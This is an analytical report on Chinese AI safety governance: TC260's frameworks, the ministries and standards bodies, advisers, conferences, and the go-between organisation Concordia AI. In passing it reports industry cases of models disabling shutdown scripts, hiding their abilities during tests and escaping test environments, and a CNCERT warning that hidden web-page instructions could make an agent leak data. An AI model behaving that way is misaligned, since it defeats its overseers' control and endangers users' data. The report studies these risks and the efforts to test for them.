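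Asking three chatbots one question illustrates the censorship but does not measure it. Nor does it show that the companies are indifferent to catastrophic risk, since a company can censor its model and also fear losing control of it. The objection does show that a promise of *anquan* is weak evidence of agreement. Looking at which harms a passage names is safer than relying on the word. Chinese officials can be precise when they want to be. TC260, for example, distinguishes misuse by mistake (误用), abuse (滥用) and malicious use (恶用) in a single sentence of Framework 3.0.

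### The 2025 framework

TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. Both are under the CAC, which guided the work, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The framework's acknowledgements also name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

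The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 treats loss of control more seriously than the first version did. It adds a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the demand that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and the proposed countermeasures include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework also warns that terrorists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training.

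The framework imposes no duties, and the CAC's announcement calls version 2.0 a "technical document", according to the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But a reader who found the framework in an English database would probably take it for law. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* files it under "Cybersecurity regulation". AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents run by a CSET project, marks the first version as "enacted" in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*.

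The framework also matters because it guides the writing of standards. Four months after version 1.0 appeared, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. According to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the framework was a roadmap for batches of new standards by 2026. A speaker in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by FAR.AI, described national standards as more authoritative than technical documents like the framework, so it matters which of the framework's warnings are included in the standards. The 2024 draft of the generative AI standard did not specify long-term risks.

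The 2025 text was not the first to raise loss of control. Geopolitechs notes that version 1.0, from 2024, already mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. The 2025 text changed only the emphasis, though Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, as China Daily (2025) reported. Secondary accounts are not always reliable when they compare the versions. Geopolitechs lists three categories of risk in version 1.0, while *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a project that keeps a European standards expert in China, lists two and treats the third as new.

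Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's main audience was domestic, although the English edition might suggest that China wrote it to impress foreigners. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event the week before the United Nations General Assembly met, and China presented a different AI initiative there. The framework's link to domestic standards is stronger evidence, because China would not need such standards for a text written only to impress foreigners.

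Loss of control is not necessarily a top priority in Beijing now. It is one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer write that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated the risk "medium-low", using a formula that weighs severity against likelihood and technical maturity. CAICT judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring.

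Version 3.0 has since replaced the 2025 text and is more concrete. A box in the Chinese text describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports. In the same document, it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so quoting either passage alone would give a false picture.

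### What machine translation leaves undone

Current AI models can turn a long Chinese document into readable English in minutes, so an organisation without a Chinese reader no longer has to wait eleven months for a standard to be translated. Their accuracy on policy texts is harder to judge. The best-known annual comparison of translation systems, at the Conference on Machine Translation, covered English into Chinese in its main 2025 task but not Chinese into English. Even a high score on Chinese into English would not show whether a system had translated *anquan* correctly in a particular clause.

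Professional translation has faults too. The official English contents list of Framework 3.0 translates 衍生, a term for indirect risks, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, as if these were separate categories. A good AI model translating the Chinese might well be more consistent.

The harder problems lie more in interpretation than in language. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* opens with the words "ChatGPT said:", evidently left in when the text was copied, and calls the framework "an updated set of rules". The English is fluent, but it wrongly suggests that the framework is legally binding. This is one careless summary from 2025, and a current model would probably answer correctly if asked directly whether the framework is binding. But the user has to think to ask, and needs some way to check the answer.

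Sometimes the Chinese original is itself confused. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence. According to Logogram, the paper presents "consciousness" in one place as something that would help machines learn as humans do, and in another as a danger because it would help them evade human control. A faithful translation would reproduce this inconsistency, and a reader needs to know the technical debate to resolve it. A Mandarin graduate without that knowledge would do little better than machine translation.

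Machine translation probably helps most with a first reading, when an analyst is choosing which ten of a hundred documents to read closely. If a translated sentence will go into a policy recommendation, an organisation still needs someone who can check it against the Chinese and who knows what the issuing body usually does with such texts.

### Reading a scientist's public statement

Chinese scientists discuss AI risk in public, but within limits. According to Logogram, a prudent scientist will generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a prominent one may repeat a message on instruction. But it says experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view, so what they choose to discuss is some evidence of what they think.

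Most of these warnings that Logogram collected came from Chinese platforms and from speeches to Chinese audiences. Warnings meant to deceive foreigners would more likely appear in English or at international meetings, so that motive is unlikely. Logogram thinks, however, that some scientists may speak about safety mainly to look farsighted, and suspects this most where their interest is recent and shallow.

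Actions are harder to fake than statements. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and had been writing about machines surpassing humans since 2015. However, his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, came to the subject later, but his laboratory is one of the most active in China on AI safety. Zhou's statements are therefore a better guide to what his institution will do, even if Huang has held his views for longer. Logogram is also sceptical of some of Zhou's claims, and sees no obvious fundamental difference between how his "safe by design" model was trained and the usual methods.

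Quotations can also mislead out of context. In 2022 Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, told a conference that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He was talking about how hard it is to make existing neural networks behave reliably, and his main worries were bias and deepfakes, but the quotation alone sounds like a warning about runaway AI. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the dangers, although he has done so consistently for years.

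The date of a statement matters because the limits on what can be said publicly change. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Dario Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower development, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Huang was not contradicting such a public position when he signed the letter in 2023. A Chinese scientist who does not endorse a slowdown now may oppose it or may be careful, and a foreign reader cannot tell which from the silence. A scientist who still argued for a pause in a Chinese newspaper would be taking a risk, and would deserve much closer attention.

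## Who makes AI policy in China and whom foreigners can reach

No single body in China is in charge of advanced AI. A foreigner who wants to discuss loss of control, or to find out which tests a new model must pass, has to choose among several government departments, the committees that write technical standards and a small circle of professors. Sheehan mapped this system in 2026, after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May to start an AI dialogue. He calls parts of his map informed speculation, because outsiders see little of the rivalries between departments. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a largely similar account.

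Ministries and agencies write almost all of China's AI regulations, while the State Council issues the large development plans. But according to Sheehan, real power lies with the Communist Party, which directs these bodies through commissions above them and Party committees inside them. Knowing which Party leader oversees an official's department helps in judging what that official can deliver.

### Five bodies at the centre

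| Body | What it decides on AI | Who stands above it | Contact with foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Binding rules on algorithms and models; clearance of chatbots before launch | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff | Little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordination between ministries; the "AI+" plan; computing power and data | The State Council, through Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | Mostly domestic work |
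| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research strategy and funding | Central Science and Technology Commission, chaired by Ding | Represented China at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses and standards; technical support for the CAC's rules | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Mainly through its think tanks and standards bodies |
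| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in international talks | Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Constant |

The CAC probably matters most to the AI risk field, because it can make companies test their models. It built its testing system to control political content, but over the past two years it has also turned to other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and psychological harm. Zhuang Rongwen, who runs the CAC, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, so information control will probably remain a priority. The Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi oversees the agency. Few foreigners know the CAC well, though it dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market. Sheehan thinks it could lead a working group on testing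 but probably not a whole Chinese delegation.

For a broad conversation about AI policy, Sheehan would go to the NDRC, the economic planning agency. After ChatGPT's release showed how far behind China was, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government. The leadership never announced this, and the evidence is indirect. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on important AI regulations. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-ministry working group, but cannot confirm it. Sheehan also values the NDRC's ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic talks with Washington. He Lifeng ran the agency until 2022, and a protégé of his runs it now.

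The Asia Society agrees that the NDRC has gained influence but notes that it is not a technical agency and works mainly on data centres and industrial policy. The NDRC might therefore be able to get other ministries to agree to a proposal on testing models but be unable to judge whether the tests were any good. There are some signs of interest in foreign contact. Before a large AI conference in July 2026, Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the NDRC, said that China would explore cooperation on AI regulation, China Daily reported.

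Responsibilities also move between ministries, so knowledge of the system goes out of date. The Ministry of Science and Technology was probably the main author of China's 2017 AI plan, and its expert committees wrote the early ethical principles. It also led the push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT had taken the lead by the time the final regulation appeared in 2025. Someone who learned the system in 2021 would now overestimate the science ministry's influence over regulation. The ministry still advises top leaders on where science is heading, and Sheehan recommends talking to it about AI's long-term effects.

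The two maps differ on who represented China at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Sheehan names Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees MIIT, while the Asia Society mentions a vice-minister of science and technology. Both may have attended. The difference in rank matters because Sheehan takes Zhang's presence as a sign that China was more engaged than in 2023, when it sent a vice-minister of science to Britain. He adds that Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas the invitation to Paris came early and was for a senior leader.

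The Foreign Ministry is the easiest of the five to reach but has the least control over what happens inside China. The head of its arms control department holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs, but according to the Asia Society, the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army. On 8 October 2026 a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new AI dialogue with the United States would first meet. She suggested asking the "competent department" (主管部门), according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Her answer suggests that another department was in charge, though she may have been avoiding the question.

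The police, the intelligence service and the army also have a stake in AI, but they seldom meet foreign AI researchers. The Asia Society warns that they can limit what Chinese negotiators may offer without joining the talks. Some of their views are public. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

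### The bodies that write tests and standards

Bodies below the ministries do much of the detailed work on AI safety. TC260, the standards committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, set up a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Previously, a TC260 group that also handled quantum computing did most of this work. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre; CAICT, the think tank under MIIT; a police research institute; and a national centre that evaluates information security.

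WG9 is large enough for outsiders to have some chance of learning what it is doing. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its meeting in Shanghai in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Members such as Concordia AI also work with foreign researchers. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published a few days later were more practical and included AI companions, data protection and the safety of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

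In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) identified TC260 as the best Chinese counterpart for work on safety standards. But because the committee covers so many technologies, they advised foreigners to seek out the individuals on it who had worked on AI safety.

CNCERT, which works under the CAC, deals with incidents as well as standards. In March 2026 it warned that hidden instructions in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data, and it now publishes separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. This experience would make it a plausible Chinese contact for the planned US-China channel for AI incidents.

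CAICT tests models and, according to Elmgren and Guest, probably has considerable influence over companies through its leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade group. In February 2026 it released a new safety benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The benchmark is evidence of what CAICT thinks is worth testing, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. In 2025 it published results only on models' false statements and the security of coding models.

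The Shanghai laboratory may have the most technical skill. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes its OpenCompass platform, which runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory's staff also know how large models work from building them. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to an Alibaba or DeepSeek model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it would judge.

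### Advisers who meet foreigners

Foreign researchers are much more likely to meet Chinese professors than officials. Academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach China's leaders, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Five of these academics appear repeatedly in international discussions of AI risk, but their access to decision-makers varies widely.

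Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has the clearest formal route into policymaking. He advises the State Council and has chaired an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms that called for AI always to remain under human control. He also leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the outside bodies the Foreign Ministry relies on for expertise. Foreigners can meet him fairly easily because he is dean of the Schwarzman Scholars master's programme, which takes about 80% of its students from outside China.

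Zhou Bowen's influence on policy is more technical. As chair of WG9, he can influence standards that developers may later have to meet in practice, so talking with him about how to test a model could be directly useful. It is less clear whether he has much say on broader questions, such as whether China should accept limits on how fast it develops AI.

Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She has long held talks with American think tanks, and in February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Her career gives her contacts in the Foreign Ministry and an understanding of how it works. But the ministry has little power over domestic AI policy, and it is not publicly known how often serving officials consult her.

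Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter, and graduates of his undergraduate programme have founded leading AI companies. He is also among the bluntest of the five, saying of advanced AI at a 2024 conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between scientists. His standing is very high, but Xi's letter does not show that Xi asks his advice on regulation.

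Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national AI governance committee and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the city government. He has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI risks. The Asia Society plans to watch whether the Chinese government includes him in its delegation to the new AI dialogue, as a clue to how the government will approach the talks.

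Zheng Nanning is less well known abroad, but there is firmer evidence of his access to the leadership. In April 2025 he briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, on AI. At a conference in Shanghai that July, he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Anyone following the conference could therefore hear the views of a scientist who had briefed the Politburo three months earlier.

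The official summary of the April session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the advisers who worry about catastrophic risk may have influenced the leadership's thinking. This is possible, but the leaders also receive reports from the CAC and the security services that foreigners never see, so the change in language does not show whose advice made the difference.

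Foreigners should also be careful about treating these advisers as independent of one another. Xue, Fu and Yao all work at Tsinghua. Xiao Qian, who wrote about the AI dialogue in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* in September 2026, is deputy director of Fu's centre and vice-dean of Xue's institute. Sun Chenghao, who argued that an AI warning system could start without strategic trust, also works at Fu's centre. A visitor who hears similar opinions from Fu, Xiao and Sun has consulted only one research centre.

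Meeting people from other institutions helps somewhat. In May 2026 AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected the views of several Chinese experts. Xiao wanted narrow cooperation, such as exchanges on testing methods and rehearsals for an AI crisis. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured sharing information about incidents, but said that China would not accept rules set by the United States alone. The newsletter cautions that these views are not official policy, although such writing influences the debate inside China.

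### Power and openness

Throughout the system, according to Sheehan, the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, and those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk. Fu Ying speaks to foreigners regularly but cannot order the CAC to do anything. Cai Qi could, but a foreign think tank has almost no chance of meeting him.

There are exceptions at the level of governments. Sheehan named He Lifeng as the natural counterpart for Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary. The two men met in New York in September 2026 to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). He Lifeng is powerful and has years of experience with Americans, but he got it by negotiating over trade with a senior official who could offer something in return. A nonprofit that wants to discuss loss of control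 can't offer trade concessions such as lower tariffs.

The Asia Society calls a related problem the "expertise-authority gap". In both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing advanced models often lack the power to make decisions, while those who have that power don't know how to test models. The Shanghai laboratory has the skill but not the legal authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for the government, but companies take part voluntarily and CAISI cannot block a release. Its standing within the government is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic.

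The two problems call for different remedies. The one Sheehan describes is mainly about access, and an introduction from a trusted professor might help. The one the Asia Society describes would remain even if every official agreed to meet, because the officials might not understand the subject. After the official talks in Geneva in 2024, some Americans complained that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* A Western specialist who finds the right official in Beijing must also find someone in Washington who can act on the result. The Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

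How much power a contact needs depends on what the foreigner is trying to achieve. An alert about an AI accident has to reach someone who can order a company or an agency to respond within hours. Technical ideas can spread without such a contact. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the Shanghai laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute to measure dangerous abilities in Chinese and foreign models. No ministers had to agree first. Sheehan expects the most important steps on AI safety to be domestic for now. If he is right, the engineers in WG9 may be more useful contacts than a vice premier, at least for people who can talk to them about testing.

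Sheehan also drew his map for Americans, and researchers from other countries may be able to get meetings that Americans cannot. China and Britain have held their own official dialogue on AI, according to AI Safety in China, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on finding weaknesses in models.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China created the association partly to give foreigners someone to talk to. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced models, and other countries followed. In 2024 the American government was preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. Sheehan reports that foreign experts on AI policy told China it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese scientists and policy experts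 who cared about safety then pressed their government to create one.

Several groups wanted to be China's official AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute before the government had chosen one. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In July the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as a sign that an official institute was coming. Sheehan heard that government departments were also competing for control of it. The government eventually combined existing organisations into an association instead of choosing one of them. They launched it in Paris in February 2025, three months after the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes.

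Foreign advice therefore seems to have had some effect, though Sheehan does not name the foreigners or say how many there were. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, also give weight to Chinese scientists' own concerns, which went back to the late 2010s. The prospect of joining an international club probably gave those scientists a better argument to put to their government. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, which would help explain why it gave the association so little to do at home.

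The association's members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under MIIT that has done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry alongside the safety researchers.

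In 2025 the association had no budget or staff of its own and only an English website. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association does not test models, although some of its members do. Its place in the government is unclear. Sheehan heard that it comes under the NDRC, and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government supports it, but its leaders have no known power over companies or ministries. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations. The listing could easily deter American researchers from talking to the academy, although it does not forbid them to.

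The association could still be a useful contact for foreign institutes that don't know whom to approach. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new world AI organisation would replace the association as China's main body for AI safety. China and 28 other countries founded that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026, but so far it has worked mostly on training and computing for developing countries. The association was still organising safety meetings that month.

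### Conferences as entry points

Conferences are the easiest way for most foreigners to meet people from these institutions. The largest is the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July. Several national ministries and the city government founded it in 2018, according to Sixth Tone, and at first it was almost entirely a Chinese event. More foreigners came in 2025, when the association hosted safety panels with international speakers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about advanced AI, met Chinese officials privately there.

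The 2026 World AI Conference ran from 17 to 20 July, and Xi gave the opening speech for the first time. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, describes the conference as a place for China to present its ideas about global AI governance. That role attracts senior officials, but it also gives Chinese speakers a reason to keep to the official position in public.

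The private meetings around the conference are more useful for building contacts, but most require an invitation. On 18 July the association held a closed evening discussion on testing and standards for advanced AI. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) reports that more than 70 people took part, including foreign delegations and embassy science officials. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* reports that a vice-minister from MIIT attended a forum on AI standards with European standards bodies on 17 July. People working on technical standards may therefore find it easier to get near a senior official than those working on catastrophic risk.

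Other events give foreigners access to different groups. The CAC otherwise deals little with foreigners, but it hosts the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, one of the few regular occasions for meeting the agency. The conference has a permanent organisation in Beijing, established in 2022, according to its *AI Technology Trends and Inclusive Development* (2026). The Beijing Academy's annual conference has included sessions on AI safety with foreign scientists, and Xue Lan's institute runs an international forum on AI governance. These two events are better for meeting scientists and policy scholars than regulators.

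Two visitors can also leave the same conference with different impressions. Alvin Graylin, who went to Shanghai in 2026 for the Asia Society, heard that regulators still understood safety mainly as information control and that companies treated it as compliance. He concluded that proposals about losing control of AI were unlikely to get far, and that it would be better to discuss how to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI. Paul Triolo, a colleague at the same event, paid more attention to the safety institutes and believed that Chinese thinking had changed a great deal in a year.

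Both may be right about the people they met. Safety researchers are the easiest Chinese experts for the AI risk field to find, and they share many of its worries, so a foreigner who talks only to them will probably overestimate how worried the regulators are. Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety testing modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But many of the contacts doubted that the United States would keep an agreement, and some remarked that AI diplomacy has no equivalent of Henry Kissinger, someone both governments would listen to.

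## The organisations that connect Western and Chinese AI safety work

A few small organisations carry information between Western and Chinese AI safety researchers, but none can speak for a government. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the *AI Safety in China* newsletter, briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), citing Politico, reports that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. The researchers may have asked elsewhere too, but the fact that they asked such a small organisation suggests that few others could answer.

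| Kind of organisation | Takes in | Produces | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-between inside China (Concordia AI) | Chinese documents, papers and conversations | English reports and briefings, tests of models, events, advice to Chinese companies | Official tolerance; trust on both sides |
| Convenor (Safe AI Forum) | Senior scientists' time and reputation | Private meetings and joint statements | Grants, travel, and scientists who keep coming |
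| Research groups (Carnegie, CSET, IAPS, the Asia Society, Oxford) | Chinese texts, interviews, visits | Papers, translations, testimony | A few staff who know China; sources who will talk |
| Newsletters (ChinAI, ChinaTalk, *AI Safety in China*) | Chinese articles, reports and speeches | Regular digests and translations | A few writers; readers' money or a parent organisation |

### Concordia AI

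Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, had worked with both Western and Chinese organisations before he set it up. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Chinese AI*, he says he started in AI at Tsinghua University and later advised OpenAI, around 2019, on how to release GPT-2, one of its early language models. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He was once an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to a Singapore conference profile, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). GovAI's *Brian Tse* credits him with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and calls his organisation Concordia Consulting, apparently an earlier name.

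Tse calls Concordia an "independent social enterprise", while the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a "startup". Neither term is a legal form. It is hard to establish from public sources what kind of legal entity Concordia is, who funds it or how much it spends, so its claim of independence is difficult to test. Concordia helps AI companies write safety frameworks and also publishes test results on leading companies' models. If the companies pay for the help, Concordia has a financial reason to treat them gently. If they don't, readers would still want to know who funds that work.

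McAleese estimated in 2025 that Concordia AI had the equivalent of eight full-time staff. At least some of them must live in China. Concordia advertised in 2025 for a biosecurity researcher who would spend at least 70% of the year in its Beijing office (*Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*). It has also recruited in Singapore for someone to write about AI governance in both China and Southeast Asia (*Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*). In December 2024, Concordia and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that develops AI tests, held a closed workshop in Singapore on safety testing, with more than 20 participants from over six countries. Western and Chinese experts can probably meet more easily in Singapore than in Beijing.

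According to Tse, Concordia takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies, and helps laboratories and companies with safety practices. It also organises international discussions and explains Asian developments to foreigners. When his interviewer compared Concordia to the American nonprofit FAR.AI, Tse agreed that the two had much in common but noted that Concordia helps set national policy and standards.

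### What Concordia produces

Concordia's best-known publication is *State of AI Safety in China*, a report it has published every year since 2023. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website. This edition counts 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced systems in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). *The State of AI Safety in China* for spring 2024 gave a monthly average of nearly 15.

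The number of research groups has changed less smoothly. Concordia identified 11 important groups in 2024 and 28 in 2026, but Tse said the 2025 report documented around 31. The definitions probably differ, since Tse was counting groups that had published a few papers on safety. The number of papers is therefore better evidence of growth, although Concordia decides which papers to count. No other organisation seems to publish a comparable series, so anyone who quotes the figures could be repeating a mistake in Concordia's method.

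Concordia's most technical work is a framework for managing severe risks, which it wrote with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and released in July 2025. The framework covers how a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, tests models and decides on safeguards. It sets red lines that a model must not cross and indicators that should give warning earlier. According to AI Safety in China, these cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between systems and AI that does AI research without control. In a companion report, staff from both organisations tested 18 leading models against the red lines and indicators.

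Western companies have published similar frameworks, so this one gives researchers on both sides some common vocabulary. The laboratory has continued the work, and AI45Lab's *Publications* lists a further safety report. The framework is not binding, but it could come to matter more through WG9, the standards group that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs and to which Concordia belongs.

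Concordia also tests models on its own. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025, covering models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It rates models that are capable but poorly safeguarded as the riskiest. Concordia's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that, over a year, the highest risk index recorded so far rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

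These increases are less alarming than they sound. A record can only rise or stay level, so one bad new model can raise it even if most models have become safer. The evidence on loss of control is also indirect, because it comes partly from an honesty test, on which only four models scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia reasonably argues that dishonest models may misrepresent their abilities and intentions, but a chatbot that lies would not necessarily try to escape control. The results on refusals are easier to interpret. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

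In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. The new version may have changed the method, so the August figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Concordia's main public event is a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 2025 conference had more than 100 forums, of which Concordia counted 16, including its own, on AI safety and governance. The speakers at Concordia's forum in 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy on technology; Zhou; and Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council. A foreigner could therefore hear two of China's better-connected advisers on advanced AI, Zhou and Xue, at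 one event.

Independent assessments of all this work are scarce. Other organisations find Concordia useful. Google DeepMind has joined its discussions, according to Maxwell, and the Carnegie Endowment has run a workshop with it. The presenter of The Cognitive Revolution called Tse's interview one of the most thorough overviews of Chinese AI governance available, but he had never been to China and said he had no expertise on it. Their trust is some evidence that Concordia's work is reliable, particularly Carnegie's, because its own analysts would notice gross errors. But there is no sign that anyone has published an audit that checks a sample of Concordia's summaries against the Chinese originals or repeats its count of papers.

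### What a Beijing base allows and prevents

Being in Beijing gives Concordia access that a foreign organisation would struggle to get. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the five most promising Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes: CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, the standards committee TC260, Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy. Concordia or Tse has worked with all of them except possibly CAICT. Tse says that technology and policy circles overlap more in Chinese cities than in the United States, where Silicon Valley and Washington have quite different cultures. If so, an organisation in Beijing should hear about policy from the engineers it already works with.

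Being based in Beijing limits what Concordia can safely say. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's long-term aims for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It is not about Concordia, but Concordia needs its place on a national standards group and so has an obvious reason to avoid attacking the government. Tse's public message to Americans is also one that Beijing would welcome. His *Time* article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, disputes the belief that America need not bother with safety because China does not.

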